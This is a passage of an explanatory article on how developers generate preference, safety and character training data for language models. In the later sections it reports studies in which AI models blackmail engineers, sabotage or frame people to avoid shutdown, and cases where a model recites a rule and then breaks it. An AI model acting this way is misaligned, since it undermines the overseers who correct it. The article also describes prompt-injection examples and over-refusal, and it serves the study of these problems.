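If one model writes both answers, they may be too similar for a model to learn much from comparing them. For Nemotron-4, NVIDIA's developers had several randomly selected intermediate models answer each prompt. They also built some harder pairs by sampling repeatedly from their best model, so that it could learn from the difference between its better and worse answers. The prompts came from the synthetic sets, real conversations, and the training portions of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH.

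Most preference data covers only a single exchange, so the developers added prompts that already contained part of a conversation. For each one, they took an opening message from ShareGPT, a collection of shared chatbot conversations, and had their models write a reply and the user's next message. The preference pair consisted of two answers to that next message.

UltraFeedback, the dataset by Cui and colleagues, established the pattern of having many models write answers and one model judge them. Four of its 17 models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 gave every answer separate scores from 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Developers could then turn the scores into pairs. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes the Tülu 3 recipe, which works similarly. It starts with 271,000 prompts and gets answers from strong models,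 some with 70 billion parameters or more. GPT-4o then scores the answers, a step that alone cost about $10,000. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt becomes the chosen answer, and a lower-scoring one becomes the rejected answer.

### Known solutions, LLM judges and reward models

When a prompt had a known solution, NVIDIA's developers compared the answers with it and paired a correct answer, as the preferred response, with an incorrect one, as the rejected response. For prompts with format instructions, a Python program checked whether the answers followed them. These labels are easy to produce and mostly reliable, but a prompt yields no pair if all the answers pass or all of them fail. Comparing answers with a known solution also doesn't detect faulty reasoning that reaches the correct final number.

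Most prompts have no objective solution. In early versions of the data, the developers gave an LLM judge the prompt and two answers and asked which was better. They then asked again with the order swapped, and kept the pair only if the judge preferred the same answer both times. (An LLM judge can also apply written principles, a method covered in the next section.)

The developers later replaced this judge with a reward model trained on HelpSteer2, the 10,000 human-annotated examples that NVIDIA released. They built the reward model by replacing the final layer of the Nemotron-4 base model, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. The new layer produces five numbers, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and a weighted sum combines them into one reward.

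Many earlier reward models learned only which of two answers people preferred. If people often prefer longer answers, such a model can learn to reward length itself. NVIDIA's developers found that models that predict the five attributes were better at separating helpfulness from length and at distinguishing between answers of similar quality. A developer can also change the weights in the sum, for example to penalise verbosity, without collecting new annotations.

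NVIDIA's developers compared the two methods on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. On its "Chat-Hard" category, where the two answers are difficult to tell apart, the reward model was right 87% of the time and the LLM judge 54%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The developers considered this category especially important for ranking synthetic answers, so they switched to the reward model for later versions of the data.

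That comparison reflects the particular judge they used more than LLM judges in general. In the same report's table, GPT-4o scored 70.4% on Chat-Hard and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 80.6%. NVIDIA's reward model led the benchmark overall with 92.0%, but it scored only 67.4% on a group of older preference datasets, where Cohere's model reached 78.2%. The developers thought this was probably because they had not trained on those datasets. If so, a reward model's accuracy depends a good deal on how closely new pairs resemble its training examples.

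### Errors that judges make

Asking the judge twice, with the answers swapped, removes verdicts that depend on position, but it doubles the number of judge calls and probably discards many close comparisons, which may be the most informative. It doesn't correct other biases, such as a preference for long answers, because an answer is equally long in either position. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) lists length, formatting and similarity to the judge's own output as superficial features that often sway LLM judges.

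The Allen Institute for AI measured the length problem in the preference data for OLMo 3, its fully open model family. In a fifth of the pairs labelled by GPT-4.1, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. The institute limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. After preference tuning, the model gave shorter answers and scored lower on some tests, especially in mathematics. But the 7-billion-parameter version ended up better after reinforcement learning, possibly because its concise answers made better use of a fixed length limit.

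Another remedy is to change the loss. Length-normalised DPO divides s(y) by the number of tokens in the answer, so that a long answer doesn't gain an advantage just by having more tokens. Curci and colleagues used this version in all their experiments. Normalisation reduces the effect of length but doesn't correct for other differences in style.

A judge's preference for text like its own is harder to correct, because neither swapping the order of the answers nor limiting their length affects it. An obvious precaution is using a judge from a different model family than the generators. NVIDIA didn't do this in its later rounds, when Nemotron models wrote answers and a reward model built on Nemotron ranked them. Human annotations may have reduced the bias, but NVIDIA doesn't report measuring it.

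The reference answers given to judges can also be wrong. NVIDIA's developers checked MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades short conversations, and found that 13 of its 30 reference answers for reasoning, mathematics and coding were wrong. Scores on the corrected test were about 0.8 points lower on average, on a ten-point scale. These errors were in an evaluation, but a wrong reference answer in training data would similarly lead a verifier or judge to reject correct answers.

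### Using the size of the gap

A reward model gives developers more than a ranking. Two answers might score 3.9 and 3.7, or 3.9 and 0.9, and DPO treats both pairs identically. It keeps trying to widen the gap between chosen and rejected answers, even if the rejected one was nearly as good. NVIDIA's developers argued that this causes overfitting and makes the model "unlearn" good answers. Their alternative, Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), sets a target for the gap instead:

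L = D[ a ‖ b ], where a = β [ s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) ] and b = η [ r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ]

In this loss, a is the gap in the model's implicit reward, the same quantity as in DPO, and b is the gap in the reward model's scores, multiplied by a constant η. The developers set η to 1. D measures the distance between the two gaps:

D[ a ‖ b ] = σ(b) log [ σ(b)/σ(a) ] + (1 − σ(b)) log [ (1 − σ(b))/(1 − σ(a)) ]

The formula is zero when a equals b and grows as they move apart. As b approaches infinity, it reduces to the DPO loss, so DPO in effect treats every chosen answer as infinitely better than the rejected one.

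The table below applies both losses to the two pairs above, whose reward gaps are 0.2 and 3. Each entry shows how strongly the loss pushes the implicit gap wider. A negative number means it pushes the gap narrower.

| Current implicit gap | DPO, either pair | RPO, reward gap 0.2 | RPO, reward gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.27 | −0.18 | 0.22 |
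| 3 | 0.05 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.44 | −0.04 |

DPO's push weakens but never stops. RPO's push stops at 0.2 for the nearly equal answers and at 3 for the clearly different ones, and it reverses if the model overshoots. RPO therefore depends on the reward model's exact scores. A scoring error that preserves the ranking changes RPO's target but has no effect on DPO.

NVIDIA started RPO from the model that DPO had produced and ran three rounds, each beginning with the result of the last. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* gives scores after each stage:

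| Stage | IFEval (instructions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | MMLU (knowledge) | MT-Bench (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on code | 46.4 | 77.6 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 6.79 |
| General SFT | 61.4 | 87.9 | 66.5 | 78.3 | 7.99 |
| DPO | 61.7 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 78.4 | 7.90 |
| RPO, round 1 | 78.2 | 91.1 | 70.7 | 78.5 | 8.21 |
| RPO, round 2 | 79.9 | 91.8 | 68.3 | 78.6 | 8.31 |
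| RPO, round 3 | 79.9 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 78.7 | 8.22 |

Instruction-following accuracy rose from 61.7% after DPO to 79.9% after RPO, and nearly all of that gain came in the first round. The final model beat the DPO model on every test in the table, although the code score dropped in the second round and the conversation score in the third.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of the new loss. RPO used 300,000 pairs to DPO's 160,000, with a looser quality filter, and started from a model already trained with DPO. A fair comparison would give DPO the same pairs and the same number of additional rounds. Without one, the 16.5-point jump in the first round could be due to the loss, the additional data or both.

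### Delta learning

Geng and colleagues proposed building preference pairs without a judge. A larger model writes every chosen answer, and a smaller model from the same family writes every rejected one. They called this delta learning because the model being trained learns from the difference, or delta, between the two answers. They hypothesized that the chosen answer need not be better than what that model can already write.

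A small experiment showed that DPO can push a model in the direction of the difference between paired answers, far beyond anything in the data. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Using DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1. This effect is useful when the preferred answers are better, but DPO can amplify any consistent difference between the answers, including one unrelated to quality.

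The team then tried the idea on Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model after its SFT stage, using Tülu 3's own prompts:

| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same 3B and 1.5B answers, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

The best of these datasets matched Tülu 3's, although the 3B Qwen model's own average was only 57.5. Generating the chosen answers took about 6% of the original compute. GPT-4o's labels matched the rule "larger is better" on 80.5% of the pairs, and using them made little difference to the average.

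The team paired Qwen models of seven sizes in every combination. The student's average score rose with the quality gap between the preferred and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. However, training the student to prefer the 72B model's answers over those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse. In both cases, even the rejected answers were much better than the student's own, so the researchers suspect that DPO taught it to avoid good behaviour.

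They also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classification method. Each model is an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between its arrow and the correct one. Subtracting the weaker teacher's arrow from the stronger teacher's gives a direction that points partly towards the correct arrow, even if both teachers are poor. This direction also contains the teachers' errors, which do most harm when they point the same way as the student's own. That rarely happens, because unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular with so many dimensions. The student therefore usually improves if training stops in time.

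OLMo 3's developers used delta learning to train a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, both with their reasoning traces included. Before this stage, a development version of OLMo 3 averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further SFT on the Qwen3-32B traces alone lowered that average to 64.5, while training on the preference pairs raised it to 72.9. The drop after SFT is surprising because Qwen3-32B itself averaged 83.2. The developers suggest that its traces were weaker than those the model had already learned from. Although preference training raised the average, it lowered the IFEval score from 79.7 to 75.2.

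### The limits of a single pair

In October 2026, Curci and colleagues tested whether delta learning works with other models. They took the preference dataset of an earlier 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, which contains answers from many models ranked by an LLM judge. They kept the prompts but regenerated all the answers with one larger and one smaller model, and did this for five such pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. The original dataset raised the OLMo model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average.

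To explain this, they suppose that the larger model uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a fraction p₁ of its answers and the smaller model uses it in a fraction p₂. A classifier that looks only at this feature can identify the chosen answer with accuracy ½ + ½|p₁ − p₂|. If the fractions are 80% and 30%, the classifier is right 75% of the time without considering quality. Adding more examples from the same two models doesn't help, because the difference between them stays the same. With many generators and a judge, a given feature appears sometimes in the chosen answer and sometimes in the rejected one, so it is a less reliable clue.

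The data contained such clues. In the pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen answer was longer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the original dataset. The OLMo 2 pairs had no length difference like this, so the team examined 11 formatting features in answers to mathematics questions. A classifier using only these features ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of generators and 100% of the time for another. During training, models learned to tell chosen from rejected answers about 27% more accurately on single-pair data than on the original data, yet they improved less on the benchmarks.

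This evidence is indirect, since the researchers didn't remove the formatting differences and train again. They did test whether more variety would help. They divided nine models into three tiers by benchmark performance and, for each prompt, paired an answer from a higher tier with one from a lower tier, still without a judge. The table gives the change in average score on seven benchmarks for four other models:

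| Model trained | Many generators, LLM judge | Single pairs, average of five | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Variety among the generators helped three of the four models, but closed at most two-fifths of the gap to the original dataset. Based on Curci and colleagues' own figures, the judge seems to contribute more than the variety they emphasise.

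It is not clear why Geng and colleagues had better results. They also matched judged data on a second model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, with averages of 55.0 and 54.8. A small quality gap can't fully explain the later failures, because some of the single pairs combined a 32B model with one of 1B or less. The two studies differed in generators, benchmarks and most of the models they trained, and any of these could matter. Even when benchmark scores rise, the larger model's answers may pass on unwanted traits such as sycophancy, which a later section covers.

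For OLMo 3's version without written-out reasoning, the developers combined both methods. Updating only the judge and generators in their older recipe gave no improvement, probably because nearly all the answers were now good. Ensuring that weak models contributed some of the answers, and always rejecting the worst one, raised the average on nine benchmarks from 55.4 to 57.4. Delta learning alone scored 57.6, and the two kinds of pairs together scored 60.4. More than two-thirds of the combination's gain over delta learning alone came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9.

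## Generating data for values, refusals and character

For safety and character, developers usually write principles or a policy describing what makes one answer better than another, then have models turn that text into examples. The text serves as the standard for judging answers, as a known solution does in mathematics, but it is much less precise because a person or model must interpret it for every prompt. Developers also hope that the trained model will apply the rules in situations that no example covers.

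### Critique and revision

Bai and colleagues established this approach with Constitutional AI. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful answers. In their main example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Finally, they ask it to rewrite the answer, and it advises against the plan. The training example pairs the original request with the rewritten answer and leaves out the critique.

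The process can run several times on one answer, with a principle drawn at random each time. Harmfulness fell with successive revisions, and asking for a critique first worked better than asking for a revision directly. The researchers fine-tuned a base model on the final revisions. The tuned model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model picked the better one according to a single principle. These choices helped train the reward model.

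Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human harmlessness labels. The test somewhat favoured the new assistant, because the researchers had told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The researchers chose the principles in what they called a "fairly ad hoc" way, and thought a wider group should redevelop them.

### A response policy for every prompt

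A principle drawn at random may have little to do with the request. In their later work on Nemotron 3, NVIDIA's developers decided what kind of answer each prompt needed before generating one. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes this pipeline, which produced about 45,000 examples for a 120-billion-parameter model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a less complete, earlier recipe, in which they added "safe prompt wrappers" to unsafe requests, used several styles of refusal, and filtered the answers with a safety classifier.

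The prompts come from four existing collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The developers added synthetic prompts about demographic bias and copyrighted text, and others meant to provoke unnecessary refusals. They also covered indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read.

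The pipeline then assigns each prompt a response policy based on its metadata, its safety category and the output of several small classifiers that check for signs of self-harm risk, demographic targeting or hidden instructions. One policy is to offer supportive resources such as a helpline, another is to refuse with a brief explanation, and a third is to answer the harmless part of a request and ignore the malicious part.

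The pipeline then generates a short reasoning trace on why the prompt may be unsafe and what limits the answer should respect. In a separate step, it generates the answer from this trace, with as few references to the policy as possible. Finally, it removes answers that a content-moderation classifier flags as unsafe.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's emails. If a classifier detects the instruction, the pipeline selects the third policy. The trace includes the point that the instruction didn't come from the user, and the answer just summarises the page. If the pipeline selects the refusal policy by mistake, the model will produce a well-reasoned refusal to summarise the page. The moderation classifier will probably let it through, since a refusal contains nothing unsafe.

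NVIDIA adapted the two-step method from OpenAI's deliberative alignment. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI adds the policy text to each prompt, instructs a reasoning model to consult it, and records both the reasoning and the answer. A judge model with access to the policy then filters out examples with unsafe answers.

For Nemotron 3 Ultra, the developers kept the 45,000 English examples and translated them sentence by sentence into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Japanese and Chinese. They translated each result back into English and compared its meaning with the original. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that they discarded examples with a similarity score below 0.8, which removed 10–15% in each language, and checked some of the best and worst translations by hand. They then sampled about 15,000 examples in each of the six languages, for a total of roughly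 135,000 with the English set.

Back-translation reveals lost or garbled meaning, but not whether an answer suits its new readers. An American helpline number, for example, would come back unchanged but be useless to someone in Japan.

### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Models learn this easily. If every training prompt that mentions poison is answered with a refusal, a model can learn to refuse based on that word alone, regardless of what the user wants.

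Developers can train a model not to judge requests by subject alone by pairing prompts that share a subject but differ in intent. For example, "How do I poison the rats in my barn?" gets practical advice with precautions, while "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" gets a refusal. WildJailbreak, a large public safety dataset, also includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The prompts that NVIDIA generated to provoke over-refusal serve a similar purpose.

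Such pairs work best when the wording makes the intent clear. Often it doesn't, since a student and a bomb-maker can ask the same chemistry question. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* proposes that when the policy restricts content but does not forbid it, the model should give general guidance without operational detail. The training data then depends less on guesses about the user's motives, but someone still has to decide how much detail to allow.

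Developers need to measure refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, because a model can get a perfect score on either measure alone by always refusing or always answering.

### A framework written by experts

Rules that most people would accept, such as giving a suicidal user a helpline number, are easier to turn into examples than rules that belong to one tradition and are disputed by its own scholars. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) tried to turn rules of the second kind into examples, using a framework based on Islamic ethics, theology and jurisprudence. The framework requires answers to distinguish consensus from legitimate disagreement and allows them to leave a choice open where the tradition does.

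Over about a year, seven experts put questions to three language models at a time and rated each answer as great, acceptable or unacceptable. They kept only questions that had drawn at least one unacceptable answer, then wrote, edited or approved a better answer to each. This produced 2,782 instruction examples, and the unacceptable answers became the rejected answers in 5,386 preference pairs. Unlike the other datasets in this section, this one is mostly human work. Only 19.5% of the instruction answers came unaltered from a model, though models translated the finished examples between Arabic and English and corrected their style.

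The team added the data to an existing mixture of almost 3 million instruction examples and trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on it. The three senior experts compared its answers to 150 new questions with those of a baseline model trained without the new data, without knowing which model had written which answer. They preferred the new model in 51.3% of judgments and the baseline in 14.4%. Adding the preference pairs helped little. The model trained on both datasets beat the one trained on instruction examples alone by 28.0% to 20.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

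About one new example per thousand was therefore enough to noticeably change the model's answers. It is less certain how much closer the answers came to the framework. The judges had helped write the framework, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance on individual questions (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement). The new model's answers also averaged 340 words, against 152 for the baseline, and longer answers won more often. Some of the extra length was intended, since the framework asks for context and reasoning.

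The preference pairs may have had the same problem that Curci and colleagues found in data from a single pair of models. Experts wrote 91% of the chosen answers and a model wrote every rejected one, so chosen and rejected answers could often be told apart by style alone.

### Open character training

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used far less human writing in *Open Character Training*. Companies train their assistants to have a certain character but don't publish their full methods, so the team developed and released one. A person writes a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as a commitment to finding humour in serious topics. The team wrote 11 constitutions, including ones for humorous, loving, sycophantic and deliberately malicious assistants.

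A larger teacher model, GLM-4.5-Air, receives the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The student answers the same prompts without the constitution. In each preference pair, the teacher's answer is the chosen response and the student's is the rejected one.

After training on these pairs, the student generates its own data. It writes 10,000 reflections on its character, in response to prompts such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Fine-tuning on this data is meant to fill in details that the constitution leaves out.

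To test whether the character was more than role-play, the team told the models to drop any act and respond naturally, then used a classifier to predict the intended character from each answer. On average, the classifier was more accurate for the trained models than for models given only a system prompt or activation steering, a technique that alters a model's internal state as it generates text.

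In another test, the original, untrained model gave the first answer and the trained model continued after the prompt "Tell me more". The table shows how well the classifier recognised the character in the continuation, on a scale from 0 to 1 (the F1 score):

| Model | Preference pairs only | Pairs and self-generated transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
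| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The self-generated transcripts clearly made the characters more persistent, but these tests measure how the characters speak more than what they do. When asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, caring and poetic versions of Llama all declined, each in its own style. Maiya and colleagues report almost no loss of ability except in the malicious character, but in their own figures both benevolent versions of Qwen dropped about seven points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

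### Documents and stories about AI

Besides chat examples that show a model how to respond, a developer can train it on ordinary-looking documents that describe how AI systems behave. The idea comes from a worry that a model may learn during pre-training that AI assistants behave dangerously, because the web contains many stories and articles about dangerous AI.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They wrote questions in which an AI must choose between an aligned action and a tempting misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. For each of 2,671 questions, language models generated about 2,800 documents showing an AI acting well in a similar situation, along with its reasons. These documents, which included news articles, research papers and film plots, made up about 1% of the training data.

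The base model trained on these documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the baseline. On 1,503 questions for which the team had generated no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing AI-related text from the training data helped less, with rates of 31% on the original questions and 22% on the 1,503 others. After identical fine-tuning and preference tuning, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates on the original questions were 9% for the model trained on the documents and 34% for the baseline.

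The questions without matching documents fairly test new subject matter, but they have the same two-choice format as the others. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a more demanding test with documents from the same dataset. The researchers used the documents for midtraining, a stage between pre-training and post-training, on a model similar in size to o4-mini. One version was trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training.

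The expected differences remained on the two-choice questions but were smaller. On most of the more realistic chat tests, the good and bad documents had similar effects, and both versions scored at least as well as the third. On agent tasks, average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, whatever the AI in the story does. It also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

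Anthropic had better results with different data. Its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several datasets for correcting this. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three staged scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

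| Additional training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, filtered for good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that reason about values | 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data is the most interesting because it looks least like the test. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the model only advises. Claude drafts a request based on part of Anthropic's constitution for its models, then improves it. It then writes an answer and rewrites it while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. Without that rewrite, the misalignment rate was 19%, so nearly all the benefit depended on the quality of the answers. The model trained on this data also did best on a broader automated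 assessment of misbehaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues separately trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters. Some of the stories narrated the characters' thoughts as they set boundaries or handled criticism. Training on a large mixture of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

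Anthropic's documents explained principles for a named assistant, while OpenAI used scenarios about AI in general. Anthropic also added safety training after the documents, which OpenAI deliberately did not do. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

### Teaching a specification before fine-tuning

A model specification is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. In model spec midtraining, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2026, the developer breaks the specification into separate values and generates many documents that explain how particular behaviours follow from them. The model trains on these documents before it trains on example chats that show the desired behaviour. The documents are meant to influence what the model learns from those chats.

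Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured the released models again on staged scenarios like Anthropic's. The fine-tuning set contained 9,963 examples with written reasoning. Misalignment rates were:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuning only | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67% | 48% | 3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 14% | 11% |

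The documents greatly reduced misalignment in one model but barely changed it in the other, where fine-tuning alone had already removed most of it. Baines and colleagues then retrained the models with some fine-tuning answers replaced by ones that violated the specification. With 2% of the answers replaced, Qwen2.5's misalignment rate rose from 6% to 31%, but the documents still gave considerable protection, since the rate without them was 65%. With 20% replaced, the rate returned to that of the original model.

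### Reciting rules and following them

A model could learn to describe its rules without acting on them. Kutasov and colleagues looked for this by comparing models trained on different sets of constitution documents. Models that recalled more facts about the constitution also blackmailed less often, which the researchers took as a sign that the models had partly internalised it. But the models also differed in how many documents they had trained on, and more documents could improve recall and conduct separately. The researchers also found a gap in internalisation, as models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

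Baines and colleagues tested this worry in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents describes clerks who follow a charter that ignores price, and another describes clerks who choose the cheapest crew. Four models wrote the documents from a shared plan covering 68 document types, and a judge rejected any that misstated the rule. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments in which both rules led to the same choice, so it could learn which rule to follow elsewhere only from the documents.

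The model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time when the rules conflicted. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, that rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the two versions showed about equal knowledge of the charter and endorsed it at similar rates, so interviews alone would not have revealed the change.

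Reinforcement learning produced a similar split in another model. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning while narrowing down the crews, then chose the cheapest. It isn't clear whether it ignored the remaining rules or failed to recall them.

Rules that appeared only in the documents also transferred poorly. In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples followed the charter but demonstrated only five of its seven clauses. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. Much of this gain came from worked examples in the documents, and the gain shrank when the researchers replaced these examples with general descriptions.

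In a second setting, the team invented a dialect of Python with eight unusual rules and fine-tuned models on programs that used four of them. This fine-tuning reduced the largest model's use of the other four rules from 75% to 50%, and the smallest model's from 48% to 9%.

These experiments used simple, invented tasks, mostly with a single training run per condition, and much shorter post-training than a commercial model's. Their results fit Anthropic's better than they first appear to, because Anthropic's best data demonstrated good reasoning as well as describing it, and its later training supported the constitution. Documents about values seem to help most when later training examples agree with them. A developer with millions of fine-tuning examples from many sources can't easily guarantee that even 98% of them do.

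## Using the trained model as the next generator, and when quality falls

Developers can use a model trained on generated data to write the training data for its successor. NVIDIA did this for Nemotron-4 and reported better data and better models each time. Other researchers saw quality and variety fall when they repeatedly trained models on the models' own output, an effect known as model collapse. These findings are compatible because alignment pipelines keep outside information that most collapse experiments remove.

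### Nemotron-4's two rounds

NVIDIA's developers called their scheme "iterative weak-to-strong alignment". They judged a model weak or strong by its benchmark scores, not its size. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* describes these steps:

1. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct generated dialogues and preference data.
2. The developers aligned an intermediate checkpoint of the Nemotron base model on this data, while pre-training continued in parallel. The result surpassed Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct.
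3. This new model replaced Mixtral as the generator and wrote better data.
4. The developers aligned a later checkpoint on the new data.

The student could surpass its teacher in the first round because the Nemotron checkpoint, even before alignment, outperformed Mixtral's base model. A Mixtral answer about tax law mainly teaches the student to address the question, put the points in order and stop. When a user later asks about something else, the student can use its own knowledge from pre-training. GPT-3 improved in much the same way in Self-Instruct, even though many of its training examples were faulty. The answers used to train NVIDIA's student were also better than Mixtral's average, since the developers filtered and ranked them.

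A teacher can still limit the data its student learns from, since rejection sampling can't supply solutions the teacher never finds. A student that is already better than its teacher may even get worse by imitating it, which could be why OLMo 3's scores fell after further fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's traces.

The developers attribute the improvement to a stronger base model and better data, and claim that each helps even when the other is held fixed. Both claims are plausible, but the report has no scores for either comparison. To separate the two effects, the developers would have had to train each checkpoint on each dataset. Instead, the base model and the data improved together, and at some point the developers also switched from an LLM judge to a reward model, so it is unclear how much the second round of data contributed.

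### ALMA: ten rounds from 9,000 labels

In *ALMA* ("alignment with minimal annotation"), Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues at Meta (2024) kept the base model fixed. They started with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model and about 9,000 labelled examples. Of these, 5,000 were prompts with answers from the open dataset Daring-Anteater. For the other 4,000, human annotators rated answers by Llama models from 0 to 10. The team compared the result with Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta had built from the same base model with millions of human annotations.

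The base model wrote 100 million unique prompts, seeing three to five of the seed prompts at a time. Common requests dominated, so the team grouped the prompts into a million clusters by meaning. Each round took one unused prompt from each of 50,000 clusters.

The team fine-tuned the base model twice on the 5,000 seed answers, with different random seeds. In later rounds, these two early models and the latest one together generated 200 answers to each prompt, and a judge picked the best. The team then fine-tuned the original base model on the seed answers plus the selected answers from every round so far.

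The judge was the same Llama model, fine-tuned on the 4,000 ratings. When it wrote a whole number, many answers tied. The team therefore averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. A judge that gives 9 a probability of 70% and 10 a probability of 30% produces a score of 9.3. Averaging raised the judge's accuracy on RewardBench from 66.9% to 84.6%, and further training on 20,000 of its own verdicts raised it to 86.3%.

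| Model | Average GPT-4o rating | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base, with three examples in the prompt | 4.00 | 1.1% |
| After fine-tuning on the seed answers | 7.94 | – |
| After ten more rounds | 8.22 | 22.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 8.25 | 22.9% |

The 5,000 seed answers account for most of the improvement. Ten rounds with half a million generated examples then closed nearly all of the remaining gap to Llama 3 Instruct. This is good evidence that a base model can supply most of its own alignment data for ordinary conversation. But models did all the grading, and the team did not study safety in depth or claim equal performance on other kinds of task. The loop was also less self-contained than the team suggests, because NVIDIA had generated most of Daring-Anteater with Mixtral and its own models. It also required a lot of computation, taking about five days on 512 H100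 processors.

The team tested several parts of the design separately. Choosing prompts by cluster instead of at random raised the average score given by the reward model Armo from 7.79 to 7.89. With the total number of answers fixed, 200 answers to each of 50,000 prompts scored higher than 100 answers to each of 100,000 (7.89 against 7.80). DPO and fine-tuning on the best answers scored about the same after five rounds of feedback, at 8.16 and 8.20.

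In another test directly relevant to collapse, the team had only the latest model write the answers, and saw more invented facts and slightly lower scores on science questions. The early models made fewer such errors and gave more varied answers, so mixing them in helped, but it raised the MT-Bench score only from 7.53 to 7.55.

Yasunaga and colleagues also found that training the judge on its own verdicts improved its overall accuracy but lowered its score on RewardBench's Chat-Hard pairs from 55.0% to 53.7%, close to guessing. The method probably worked anyway because picking the best of 200 answers depends largely on avoiding the clearly bad ones.

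### Refitting a normal distribution

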